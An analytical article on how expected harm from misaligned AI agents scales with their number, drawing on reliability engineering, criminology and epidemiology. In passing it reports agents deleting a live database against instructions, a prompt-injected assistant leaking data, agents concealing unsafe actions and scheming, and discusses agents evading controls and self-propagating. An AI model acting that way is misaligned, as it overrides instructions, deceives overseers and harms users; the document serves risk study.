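# How risk scales with the number of independently deployed autonomous agents

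## Agents, harmful acts and the rates that connect them

An AI agent is a running AI system that pursues a task through its own actions. A chatbot returns text, but an agent can also browse websites, send email, edit files or spend money. Companies and private users now run millions of agents. Developers try to make each one behave as intended, but no method guarantees it. Assessing the risk therefore requires asking how total harm grows with the number of agents, separately from how safe any single agent is.

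Suppose a million people each have an AI assistant, and each assistant has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing something seriously harmful that neither its owner nor its maker wanted, such as draining a stranger's bank account to complete a purchase. An owner can reasonably ignore a risk that small, but anyone responsible for all million assistants should expect an average of about one such act a year. With a billion assistants, the average would be about a thousand a year, even though no single assistant had become more dangerous.

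The multiplication is trivial, and most of the difficulty is in determining its inputs, starting with what counts as an agent and what counts as harm.

### Agents, models and value divergence

An agent is distinct from the model it runs on, which is a trained network that can drive any number of agents at once. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) describes today's agents as large language models with tools, which are functions that an agent can call to read or change something outside itself. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) proposes studying agents the way epidemiologists study people, treating the agent as the person and the model as the person's genes. The analogy is useful but fits some products badly. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, route different tasks to different models. A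 Dot therefore has no single set of genes.

Value divergence means that an agent pursues goals, or accepts harm to others, that its developer and user would reject. It differs from honest error, where the agent pursues the right goal but makes a mistake, and from misuse, where a person uses the agent for a harmful purpose.

Misuse is usually easier to rule out than error, which can be very hard to tell apart from value divergence after the event. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 publicly disclosed events, describes a coding agent on the programming platform Replit that reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, during a freeze on changes and after repeated instructions to change nothing. This was an error if the agent failed to connect the freeze with the command it was running, but value divergence if it took account of the instruction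 and went ahead anyway because deletion served its task. The registry's category for failures that no adversary triggered, which has 92 records, does not separate the two. A count of such failures therefore includes an unknown number of errors as well as cases of value divergence.

A harmful act is an action by an agent that causes a stated kind of harm. The kind must be stated because a rate of lost files does not measure the rate of deaths. The harm must also have occurred. In June 2025 researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. Kumar and colleagues list this as a demonstrated capability because no source documented harm to a customer. Unlike the Replit deletion, the Copilot demonstration therefore does not count as a harmful act.

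### Prevalence, incidence and the unit of a rate

Epidemiologists distinguish between how many people have a condition and how many new cases arise, and the same distinction applies to agents. Prevalence is the share of agents that have a harmful disposition at a given moment. Incidence is the number of new harmful acts per unit of exposure, the amount of activity during which such an act could have occurred. In an analysis of smoking and stroke from the Nurses' Health Study, which Jiang and Colditz use as their template, 118,539 women contributed 908,447 person-years of exposure over eight years. The natural units for agents are tasks, hours of running time or agent-years.

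If a hundred out of ten million equally busy agents have a harmful disposition, its prevalence is one in 100,000. If each of those hundred acts on its disposition in one task out of a thousand, the incidence across all ten million agents is ten harmful acts per billion tasks. Removing the tools that the hundred need to do the harm would reduce the incidence to zero without changing the prevalence. Stein similarly says that the underlying model determines the tendency to misbehave, while the available tools determine whether that tendency leads to harm.

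The probability of a harmful act, usually written *p*, needs a unit, because a developer could truthfully quote "one in a million" for very different amounts of harm. The opening example used one in a million per agent-year. If the figure were instead one in a million per task, and each assistant completed 20 tasks a day, or 7,300 a year, a million assistants would produce about 7,300 harmful acts a year instead of one.

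A rate per task also cannot be converted directly into a share of agents. Jiang and Colditz gave 200 agents, running on nine models, the same 18 tasks in a simulated workplace and logged every action. They looked for "probing", which includes opening files outside the task folder and trying something that the environment blocks. Probing is not harmful in itself, but it could lead to harm. It occurred in 641 of 3,600 tasks, or 18%, and 72 of the 200 agents, or 36%, probed at least once. If every agent had faced the same 18% chance on every task, about 97% of them would have probed at some point. Instead, most never did, and those that did averaged about nine tasks each.

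### Two meanings of "independent"

Agents are independently deployed when different parties launch them without coordination. They are statistically independent when a harmful act by one agent doesn't change the probability that another will commit one. Neither implies the other, because the first depends on who launched the agents and the second on what causes their harmful acts.

Suppose a thousand firms that have never heard of one another each set up an agent to pay invoices, all on the same model. The agents are independently deployed, but if the model has a flaw that shows up on a certain invoice format, the first bad payment is a reason to worry about the other 999 firms. Conversely, one company might launch ten thousand agents and see nearly independent failures, if each failure came from some oddity of a particular task.

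The first situation is likely to be common. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that the cost of training leading models keeps their number small, so many agents will run on a few similar models and share their failure modes. Overlapping training data may make even rival models alike. However, they also note that new developers had recently built cheaper models that matched the state of the art.

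A second experiment by Jiang and Colditz gives a rough idea of how similarly two agents on the same model behave, though for wrong answers rather than harmful acts. They gave 106 agents 20 data-analysis tasks each, and 30% of the answers were wrong or missing. When two agents on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. If each answer had independently had a 30% chance of failure, the two would have differed in about 42% of pairs. So copies of a model tend to succeed and fail together, but not always. Some of this similarity must come from the tasks, since a hard task is hard for every model.

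### How many agents there are

The best-documented large population of agents is probably Muse, Meta's personal agent, which can browse the web, send email and book travel. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse agent between September 8 and October 21, 2026. A quarter of them used it daily. The most common use was shopping, with an average purchase of over $200.

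The number of accounts is a poor guide to activity. According to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, internal data from the weeks after launch showed that a little over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, and over 4 million used it in some way.

OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and opened them to the $20 tier on December 2. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as able to take on "ongoing responsibilities", and the company has turned them on by default for its Enterprise customers. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor Forlini's report gives the number of users. The number of agents could not be inferred from that figure alone, because OpenAI plans to let one person run several Dots, as Bonifacic (2026) reported at the launch in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*.

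Only estimates exist for the number of active agents worldwide. The market research firm IDC put it at 28.6 million in 2025 and forecast 79.4 million for 2026 and about 2.2 billion for 2030, according to TMTPost's *IDC：2030年全球活跃Agent数量或将超过22亿个*. It made that forecast in July 2026, before Muse or Dots existed as products. For China alone, TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) gives 4.95 million active agents in 2026.

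In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents AI hardware could run. They took projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need, worked out how many chips this allows, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. The result was tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion on a cheaper one. They count each continuously running session as one agent, which is far more activity than a Muse account that someone opens on weekends. The estimate is of capacity, and they leave open whether there will be enough demand to use it.

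What agents can do has changed along with their number. Stein collected 177,436 public tools that developers had created for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. Over those 16 months, the share of downloads going to tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65%. Stein could match downloads to only about a fifth of the servers that host the tools, and downloads measure installations, not how often agents call the tools.

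No public figure exists for total exposure, meaning how many tasks all these agents complete in a year and how many of those tasks involve access to money, private data or critical systems. Records of harm do not measure exposure either. Kumar and colleagues warn that their 487 records cannot yield a failure rate because they include no count of deployed agents. The registry would look the same whether a hundred incidents occurred over a million agent-years or a billion.

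### The argument from numbers

With these terms in place, the case for worrying about numbers runs as follows:

1. The rate of harmful acts from value divergence is low but not zero.
2. Agents are very numerous and becoming more so.
3. Agents act independently of one another, in the statistical sense.
4. Harms add up, so that the total is the sum of what each agent does.
5. Safeguards do not improve as fast as the number of agents grows.
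6. Therefore expected harm rises with the number of agents.

Premise 2 is the least likely of the five to be false. Premise 3 is the one people are most likely to accept by accident, because they hear "independently deployed" and assume that the agents also fail independently. It also matters less to the conclusion than it seems to, because the average number of harmful acts is the same whether or not agents fail independently. Independence affects whether those acts happen a few at a time or all at once.

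Premise 4 could fail in either direction. Well-behaved agents might prevent or repair some of the damage, in which case the sum overstates it, or agents might make one another worse. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, analyse misaligned agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. In their theory, this population dies out below a critical size and grows rapidly above it, even though no individual agent has become more capable. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, had a similar but less precise worry, that people will lose track of millions of agents whose joint behaviour nobody foresaw.

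Premise 5 is the one that most needs empirical support. IDC forecasts that the number of active agents will grow about 28-fold between 2026 and 2030, so the rate of harmful acts per agent would have to fall to a twenty-eighth of its present value to keep expected harm constant. It is hard to say whether that is plausible. Wong (2026), in *Who's counting the agent army?*, writes that agents are growing faster than the controls to manage them, but this is a columnist's judgement about financial firms, not a measurement. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents limited their autonomy, typically to no more than ten steps before a human intervened. Such limits could hold the rate down if firms keep them as agents take on longer tasks.

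The main opposing argument is that the danger comes from the model rather than the number of its copies. Stein writes that an alignment failure in a widely deployed model affects every agent built on it, and that a single bad update could set off failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure. On this view, deploying a million agents amounts to a handful of large gambles, one for each widely used model, rather than a million small independent ones. The main question is then whether any of those models has a serious flaw.

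The opening example shows that the two views can agree on the average number of harmful acts and still differ widely. Suppose one in a million is instead the yearly chance that a shared flaw makes all million assistants do harm together. The expected number of harmful acts is still one a year, but almost every year has none and a rare year has a million. Adding assistants increases the number of harmful acts in that rare year without making such a year more likely.

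Whether agents with a shared flaw fail separately or together depends a good deal on what triggers it. If the trigger is an unusual request from one user, the failures will be scattered and look much like independent ones, and more copies will mean more chances of a failure. A flaw triggered by a date, a news event or a software update will appear in all the agents at once. Ten million agent-years without a harmful act would therefore be strong evidence of a low rate if agents fail separately, but much weaker evidence if they all share a flaw whose trigger has not yet occurred.

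## How expected harm grows with the number of agents

The average number of harmful acts per year in a population of agents grows without limit as the number of agents *N* grows, while the probability of at least one harmful act per year cannot pass 100%. People often treat these as the same figure because both are calculated from *N* and the rate *p*.

### The expected number of harmful acts

Suppose each of *N* agents has a probability *p* of committing a harmful act within a year. Score an agent 1 if it commits one and 0 if it does not. Its average score is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is just *p*. The number of harmful acts is the sum of all the scores, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. So the expected number is *p* added up *N* times:

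expected number of harmful acts = *Np*

If some agents are riskier than others, the expected number of harmful acts is the sum of their individual rates. If one agent can commit several harmful acts in a year, the formula still holds with *p* as its average number of harmful acts per year.

The derivation says nothing about how one agent's behaviour relates to another's. Two agents with a 10% chance each are enough to see why it doesn't need to:

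| Relation between the two agents | Neither acts | Exactly one acts | Both act | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 81% | 18% | 1% | 0.2 | 19% |
| Always act together | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.2 | 10% |
| Never act together | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.2 | 20% |

Each agent has a 10% chance in every row, so the expected number is always 0.2, but the chance of at least one varies.

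### The probability of at least one harmful act

An agent gets through the year without a harmful act with probability 1 − *p*. If agents fail independently, the probability that all of them get through is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. Therefore:

probability of at least one = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the version of the formula for unequal rates, which multiplies together a separate 1 − *p* for each query a model receives. This multiplication requires independence. If agents built on one model tend to fail together, the formula overstates the chance of at least one harmful act, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the evidence for such joint failures in deployed systems as limited.

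For small *p* there is a handier form. The natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is very close to −*p*, so (1 − *p*)^*N* is very close to e^(−*Np*), where e is about 2.718. This gives the Poisson approximation:

probability of at least one ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

Only the product *Np* matters here. A thousand agents at one in a thousand carry almost exactly the same risk of at least one harmful act as a million agents at one in a million. With *p* fixed at one in a million per agent-year, the two quantities come out as follows:

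| Agents | Expected harmful acts per year | Probability of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 | practically 100% |

In the top two rows, the expected number of harmful acts a year is close to the probability of at least one (0.1 and 9.5%, for example). The two differ clearly at a million agents, where the average is one harmful act a year but about 37% of years would have none, 37% would have exactly one and 26% would have two or more. It is easy to confuse the expected count with the probability. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does so for a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. It gives the chance of at least one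 harmful output as 1, which is the expected count, when the chance is 63%.

Past ten million agents, the probability of at least one harmful act is almost 1 and can barely rise, but the expected number of harmful acts still grows tenfold with each row. A billion agents would commit a hundred times as many harmful acts as ten million, but someone who tracked only the probability would see almost no difference.

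Angell and colleagues' main experiment shows how quickly the chance of at least one harmful answer grows with repetition. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a scam email. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one. If each answer to a request has about a 1-in-14,000 chance of being harmful, there are even odds that 10,000 answers will include at least one harmful one. These are cases of misuse, but the same arithmetic applies to value divergence.

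### Recoverable and irreversible harm

The right measure of expected harm depends on whether a second event would add about as much harm as the first. If it would, the harms add up, and the relevant figure is the expected number of acts multiplied by their average severity. This applies when agents drain bank accounts, since the bank can refund each owner and the next drained account is as bad as the last. It also applies to deaths from a society's point of view, because a second death is as bad as the first, even though each one is irreversible for the victim.

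An increase in average severity can outweigh a fall in the number of incidents. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, reported in July 2026 that airline accidents fell from 95 in 2024 to 85 in 2025, and fatal accidents from ten to four. Yet deaths rose from 296 to 387, because a single accident killed 260 people. If a few agents control something as consequential as an airliner, total harm could likewise rise even as the number of harmful acts falls.

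If agents could help to cause an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, the relevant measure is the chance that it happens at all, because it could happen only once. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent independently had a one-in-ten-billion chance per year of causing such a catastrophe. With the 79 million active agents that IDC forecast for 2026, the total chance would be about 0.8% a year. With the 2.2 billion it forecast for 2030, the chance would be about 20% a year, and about 89% over a decade if the number of agents stayed the same.

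For these catastrophes, *Np* is still a useful upper bound, because the chance of at least one event cannot exceed the expected number of events, even if the agents' failures are correlated. A developer who could show that *Np* is one in a million would therefore have shown that the chance of any such catastrophe is at most one in a million.

### Busier agents

So far *p* has been a rate per agent-year, which doesn't show how much each agent does. If each agent completes *m* tasks a year and the rate is *q* per task, the expected number of harmful acts a year is *Nmq*, and the probability of at least one is about 1 − e^(−*Nmq*). The number of agents and the number of tasks per agent appear only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect. If *q* is one in a million, a thousand agents completing a million tasks each should produce 1,000 harmful acts, the same number as a million agents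 completing a thousand tasks each.

Expected harm also grows with the time each agent runs. An agent used for five hours a week runs for 260 hours a year, while one that never stops runs for 8,760. If a million people switched from the first kind of use to the second, exposure would grow about 34-fold with no new agents. Expected harm would grow by the same factor if the extra hours are as risky as the old ones and riskier agents are no more likely than others to become busier.

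Whether safety appears to be improving can also depend on the unit. If the rate per task halves while each agent takes on five times as many tasks a year, the rate per agent-year rises 2.5-fold. Aviation researchers face the same choice between deaths per mile, per flight hour and per boarding. According to the MIT News article *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, MIT professor Arnold Barnett prefers deaths per boarding because passengers want to know their odds of dying on a given flight. Someone who hires an agent for one job would want the rate per task, but a regulator needs the total.

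### If the rate falls as the population grows

All of this treats *p* as fixed while *N* changes. A simple way to relax that is to let *p* fall as a power of *N*, so that *p* = *cN*^(−*b*), where *c* is a constant and *b* measures how quickly the rate falls. The expected number of harmful acts is then *N* × *cN*^(−*b*), or *cN*^(1 − *b*). The table gives the effect of a tenfold rise in *N*, and of the 28-fold rise that IDC forecasts between 2026 and 2030:

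| What happens to *p* when *N* rises tenfold | *b* | Harmful acts after a tenfold rise | Harmful acts after a 28-fold rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stays the same | 0 | × 10 | × 28 |
| Halves | 0.3 | × 5 | × 10 |
| Falls to a quarter | 0.6 | × 2.5 | × 3.8 |
| Falls to a tenth | 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

If the number of agents grows tenfold and the rate of harmful acts per agent halves, the expected number of harmful acts is five times as high. To keep that number constant, the rate *p* must be proportional to 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of agents. Each 1% increase in the number of agents then requires roughly a 1% reduction in the rate. If agents also gain access to systems where they can do more damage, the rate has to fall faster, because the quantity to hold constant is *Np* times the average severity.

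Keeping *Np* constant is also less adequate for irreversible catastrophes than for recoverable harms. A steady 1% chance of catastrophe per year gives a 63% chance over a century and approaches certainty after that. If the annual chance started at 1% and halved every decade, the total chance over all future time would be about 13%. To keep the long-run risk low, *p* has to keep falling faster than *N* grows.

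### Why experience might keep harm constant

Adding agents could lower the rate of harm per agent, because each harmful act reveals a flaw the developer can fix. In an ideal case, total harm would not grow with the number of agents. Suppose a model has a fixed set of flaws, and its developer fixes each flaw in every agent right after the first harmful act it causes. Each flaw then causes at most one harmful act, whether a thousand agents run on the model or a billion. More agents only make the flaws surface sooner. Software comes closer to this ideal than most products because one update can reach every copy.

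When a flaw takes time to fix, the expected harm grows with the number of agents. If the flaw causes harmful acts at a rate of *q* per agent-year among *N* agents, and the fix arrives *d* years after the first harmful act, the expected total is 1 + *Nqd*. With a rate of one in 100,000 per agent-year and a fix that takes a month, ten million agents would commit about eight more harmful acts after the first, and a hundred million would commit about 83.

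Developers also have to find out that something went wrong. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) studied agents that behaved unsafely in response to ordinary errors, such as an obstacle to finishing a task. The agents failed to report half of this behaviour to the user.

Fixing a flaw after it has caused an irreversible catastrophe is too late, but a failed attempt can warn the developer in time. *Safety Cases* (2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is safe to deploy, calls 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* a "naive model" partly for this reason. It considers a developer that withdraws all its AI systems as soon as it catches one attempting a catastrophe. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, fails and is caught with probability *k*, and otherwise fails unnoticed, so that another attempt can follow. However many agents are deployed, the chance that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches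 one is at most *s*/(*s* + *k*). With *s* at 1% and *k* at 49%, that limit is 2%, whereas the naive formula would approach 100% as the number of agents grows.

The risk could easily exceed that ceiling. An agent whose failed attempt goes unnoticed may learn about the controls and do better next time, and many agents might make their attempts at once, before anyone can respond. If agents made ten more attempts before the shutdown took effect, each with a 1% chance of success, the risk in the example would rise from 2% to about 11%. The response policy also assumes that someone can withdraw all the agents, which nobody can do when thousands of firms have launched their own on models from several developers.

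Aviation is probably the best real example of experience reducing risk faster than growth adds to it. MIT News reports Barnett's estimate that one passenger died per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a 39-fold improvement. Traffic grew by much less, so aviation more than met the condition for constant harm. Barnett credits technology such as collision avoidance systems, extensive training and the work of safety agencies. Experience alone does not seem to be enough, since passengers in the countries with the weakest safety records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the strongest.

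IDC forecasts that the number of agents will grow about 2.3-fold each year. To keep the number of harmful acts constant, the rate of harmful acts per agent would have to fall by about 56% a year, much faster than the risk of flying, which fell by about 7% a year.

### Why the rate may not fall fast enough

Since 1964, when Duane examined tests of aircraft accessories, reliability engineers have studied how quickly repairs reduce failures. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes the usual procedure, in which engineers test a system, work out why it failed, fix the cause and test again. The failure rate tends to fall as a power of the total time on test. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, puts the typical exponent at 0.3 to 0.6. In its worked example, a system fails ten times in 1,500 hours, with eight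 of the failures in the first 800 hours, which gives an exponent of about 0.52.

If *N* grows by a steady percentage each year, the agents' cumulative running time grows at the same rate, and the exponent serves as *b*. The range of 0.3 to 0.6 then corresponds to the middle rows of the table above, where harm would grow between 2.5-fold and fivefold for each tenfold rise in the number of agents. The National Research Council explains such diminishing returns by noting that the most frequent failures show up first, and fixing them helps most.

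Even this may be too optimistic. In *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, Harry Jones of NASA (2022) points out that improvement usually stops at some point, leaving a constant rate of failures that are rare or that nobody can correct. If the failure rate has such a floor, *f*, the expected number of harmful acts becomes *fN* + *cN*^(1 − *b*). With enough agents, the *fN* term dominates and harm is proportional to *N* again.

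Reliability also depends on the conditions of use. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair at low temperatures and then test at high ones, where it may do worse than before despite the fixes. Agents keep encountering new conditions. Stein lists several ways tools expand what agents can do, including moves from constrained to unconstrained settings, from low to high stakes, and from human-written to AI-written tools. Jones, Tong and colleagues assume in their forecasts that future queries will resemble past ones, but they acknowledge that users may put models to new uses as capabilities improve.

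British cycling is an example of how expansion into riskier settings can cancel a safety effect. Places with more cyclists tend to have fewer injuries per cyclist, which researchers call "safety in numbers". Elvik (2019), in *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed*, models the effect with a *b* of 0.6, though he considers its causes too poorly understood to call it causal. Aldred, Goel and colleagues (2017), in *Contextualising Safety in Numbers*, found the effect across 202 areas of Britain. But between 2001 and 2011 the number of people cycling to work rose by 14%, while deaths and serious injuries among cyclists rose by 18%, partly because cycling grew in places that had already been more dangerous. Agents could follow the same pattern if each use becomes safer but growth comes mostly from riskier uses.

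Greater ability could raise the rate directly. *Agent Meltdowns* finds that stronger models are better at getting around obstacles, including by harmful means, though most of its data come from one family of models. But *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which tested models in scenarios where behaving well has a downside, found that models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others. Training that improves behaviour in general could therefore lower many rates at once. The best model scored 4.66 out of 5 and the worst 2.92, so the choice of model could also matter a good deal. However, the paper warns that benchmark scores do not reliably predict behaviour in deployment.

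Developers can only fix the problems they look for before release or notice afterwards. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reproduced the misaligned behaviours behind an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Current alignment tests do not screen for most of those behaviours. The researchers expect wider deployment and new capabilities to cause more kinds of unpredicted incidents.

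Incident counts so far give no sign that harm is holding constant. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected 698 publicly reported incidents related to scheming, the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose from 65 to 319, or 4.9-fold. If people reported a constant share of incidents, the rate fell only if exposure grew more than 4.9-fold in about four months. General hostility to AI does not explain the increase, since negative posts about AI rose only 1.3-fold over the same period. But the share reported may well have changed, because people may have become better at spotting and documenting this behaviour. Elvik's figures show how much room there can be for reporting to increase, since police in Oslo recorded only 125 of the 1,673 cyclists injured in traffic in 2014.

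## Why a few agents may cause most of the harm

The expected number of harmful acts depends on the agents' average rate, not on how evenly the risk is spread among them. But uneven risk changes how many agents do harm, how often they repeat it, and how easily a test can miss them.

Suppose a million agents each do 1,000 tasks in a year. In case A, every agent has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful act on each task. In case B, 100 agents have a 1% chance on each task and the rest have none.

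| | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harmful acts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Agents that commit at least one | about 1,000 | 100 |
| Harmful acts per such agent | almost always 1 | about 10 |
| Expected harmful acts if someone shuts down each agent after its first | about 1,000 | 100 |
| Chance that testing 1,000 random agents on 1,000 tasks each reveals any harmful act | 63% | 10% |

Shutting down agents after their first harmful act prevents almost no harm in case A, because those acts happened by chance and the same agents would rarely have repeated them. In case B it prevents 90% of the harm, so the choice between targeted and general prevention depends heavily on which case is closer to the truth. Testing is less reliable in case B. A random sample of 1,000 agents would usually include none of the risky ones, so testers would see no risk. If the sample did include one, they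 would see about ten harmful acts and overestimate the total tenfold.

In both cases, the yearly total is usually within about 60 of 1,000. If each of the million agents instead had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being risky, there would still be 100 risky agents on average, but the total would typically vary about three times as much because the number of risky agents would also vary.

The agents in Jiang and Colditz's simulated workplace were somewhere between the two cases, since 36% of them did all the probing. The data on repetition are much better for people.

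### Repeat offenders

The best-known study is *Delinquency in a Birth Cohort* (1972), in which Marvin Wolfgang, Robert Figlio and Thorsten Sellin traced the police records of every boy born in 1945 who lived in Philadelphia from his tenth to his eighteenth birthday. *The 1945 and 1958 Birth Cohorts* (Wolfgang, Figlio and Tracy, 1982) reports that the 9,945 boys had 10,214 recorded offences and that about 35% had at least one. The 627 boys with five or more, whom the researchers called chronic offenders, made up 6.3% of the cohort and committed 52% of the offences.

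If all the boys had been equally likely to offend, with an average of 1.03 offences each, only about 40 would have reached five offences by chance, far fewer than actually did.

Statisticians often describe unequal counts like these with the negative binomial distribution. It assumes that each person has an underlying rate, that these rates vary around a mean *m*, and that luck determines how many offences a person with a given rate actually commits. The dispersion parameter, *k*, measures how similar the rates are. A small *k* means that a few people have very high rates and most have rates near zero, while a very large *k* means that everyone has almost the same rate. The share of people with no offences is:

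(1 + *m*/*k*)^(−*k*)

In Philadelphia that share was 65%, which implies a *k* of about 0.28. Although this value comes only from the boys with no record, it also predicts the rest of the distribution quite well:

| Offences per boy | Equal risk | Negative binomial, *k* = 0.28 | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 65% | 65% |
| One | 37% | 14% | 16% |
| Two to four | 27% | 14% | 12% |
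| Five or more | 0.4% | 6.5% | 6.3% |
| Share of all offences by boys with five or more | 2% | 49% | 52% |

A good fit doesn't prove that the boys differed from the start. About 53% of those with one offence went on to a second, slightly under two-thirds of those went on to a third, and after that the chance of another ranged from 71% to 82%. The chance may have risen because the boys most likely to reoffend were the ones left at each stage, or because each offence made the next more likely. Both explanations could apply to agents, but the second requires an agent to carry something over from one task to the next, so it can't apply to agents that start every task from the same state.

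Later studies have found similar concentration. Tracy, Wolfgang and Figlio (1990), in *Prevalence of Delinquency*, report that 7.5% of 13,160 Philadelphia boys born in 1958 were chronic offenders. In an earlier analysis, Wolfgang and colleagues attributed 61% of that cohort's offences to this group. Martinez, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Ravenous wolves revisited*, reviewed 73 studies and combined those with enough detail. They found that the most active 10% of people accounted for about 66% of crime, while among offenders alone, the most active 10% accounted for about 41%.

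The most extreme figures come from Sweden. Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013), in *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 %*, linked national registers for 2,393,765 people born between 1958 and 1980. Only 3.9% had any conviction for a violent crime, and the 1.0% of the population with three or more accounted for 63% of all such convictions. Violent crime is much rarer than crime in general. Jonasson and Lindström (2025), in *Percentage of population found guilty of offences*, report that 20.2% of Swedes born between 1958 and 2007 had been found guilty of at least one offence of any kind.

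Part of that 63% reflects how rare violent convictions are. If everyone in Falk and colleagues' data had carried the same risk, the most convicted 1% would still have accounted for about 15% of convictions, because most people would have had none. Repeat convictions are better evidence of unequal risk. Equal risk would have produced about 350 people with three or more violent convictions, but there were 24,342.

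The same caution applies even more to agents, whose harmful acts are probably much rarer. In case A, 0.1% of the agents commit all the harmful acts even though every agent is equally risky. Knowing only that 0.1% of agents caused all the harm is therefore not enough to tell whether those agents differ from the others. We would also need to know whether the same agents caused harm repeatedly.

The human figures have weaknesses too. Police records show what officers noticed, and officers may watch known offenders more closely, which would exaggerate how concentrated offending is. The cutoff for a "chronic" offender is also arbitrary, and Martinez and colleagues found definitions ranging from three offences to fifteen. Chronic offenders can be identified only in hindsight. Of the Philadelphia boys born in 1945 who had a first offence, 82% never reached a fifth.

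### Superspreading

Epidemiologists use the negative binomial distribution to model how many people each infected person infects. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, fitted it to contact-tracing data for eight diseases and found that infectiousness was often very unequal. In the SARS epidemic, a few people infected unusually large numbers of others. The paper's estimate of *k* for SARS was about 0.16, which means that infections were distributed even more unequally than offences among the Philadelphia boys.

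Such inequality makes outbreaks rarer but more explosive. Suppose each case infects two others on average. If all cases are equally infectious, 14% infect nobody, and an outbreak that begins with one case has a 20% chance of dying out by itself. With a *k* of 0.16, 66% of cases infect nobody, and the outbreak has an 84% chance of dying out. The average is still two, so the outbreaks that grow include some cases that infect dozens.

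The comparison with agents holds only if one harmful agent can draw in others, for example by passing on malicious instructions. If agents do spread harm this unevenly, a run of small incidents offers little reassurance. If each harmful agent draws in two others on average and *k* is 0.16, there is a 17% chance that ten separate incidents in a row would die out, compared with about one in ten million if every harmful agent were equally contagious.

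### The offender when agents are copies

People differ in lasting ways, so it makes sense to rank them by risk. Among people convicted of violent crimes, Falk and colleagues found that personality disorders, drug offences and a first violent conviction before the age of 19 each roughly doubled the odds of becoming a persistent offender. A copy of a model has no such history. If a million agents run on the same model with the same instructions and tools, they start with the same disposition, and case A looks like the better description.

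But agents on the same model rarely share everything else. The level of risk may be stable for a configuration, meaning a particular combination of model version, instructions, tools, user and environment, rather than for a model. The 100 risky agents in case B might all belong to one firm that told them to hit a sales target whatever it takes, and the same model might be harmless elsewhere.

Crime can be similarly concentrated in a few places. Martinez and colleagues cite a study in which about 5% of street segments in Seattle accounted for about half of the city's police incident reports. A configuration can stay dangerous while its owner replaces one agent after another, just as a street corner can stay dangerous for years while the people on it come and go.

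Concentrated risk can be hard to see when investigators count harmful acts by agent. In a third case, a million agents again do 1,000 tasks each, but they are divided into 1,000 configurations of 1,000 agents each. One configuration has a one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful act per task, and the others have none. The expected total is still 1,000 harmful acts. About 632 agents commit at least one, and most of those commit exactly one, so the records look much like those in case A. Shutting down each agent after its first harmful act prevents only 37% of the harm. But an investigator who sorted the same records by configuration would find that every harmful act came from the same one.

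Shutting down an agent also achieves less than imprisoning a person if the owner can launch an identical agent a minute later. Configurations can be copied, unlike offenders. If another 10,000 agents adopted the risky setup in case B, perhaps because someone had published it as a template, the expected number of harmful acts would rise from 1,000 to 101,000 a year. But correcting one template could remove the risk from all the agents that use it, and no comparable fix exists for a thousand separate offenders.

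Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, asks whether theories of human crime can explain harm by interacting agents. He concentrates on two theories. In differential association theory, people learn crime from those close to them, and social learning theory adds the effects of reward, punishment and imitation. Agents that learn from one another could plausibly pick up harmful behaviour in similar ways. But he notes that machine learning is a statistical process, that agents lack guilt and empathy, and that they may imitate one another much faster and on a larger scale than people do. He also expects models to behave less like people as developers train them on more model-written text.

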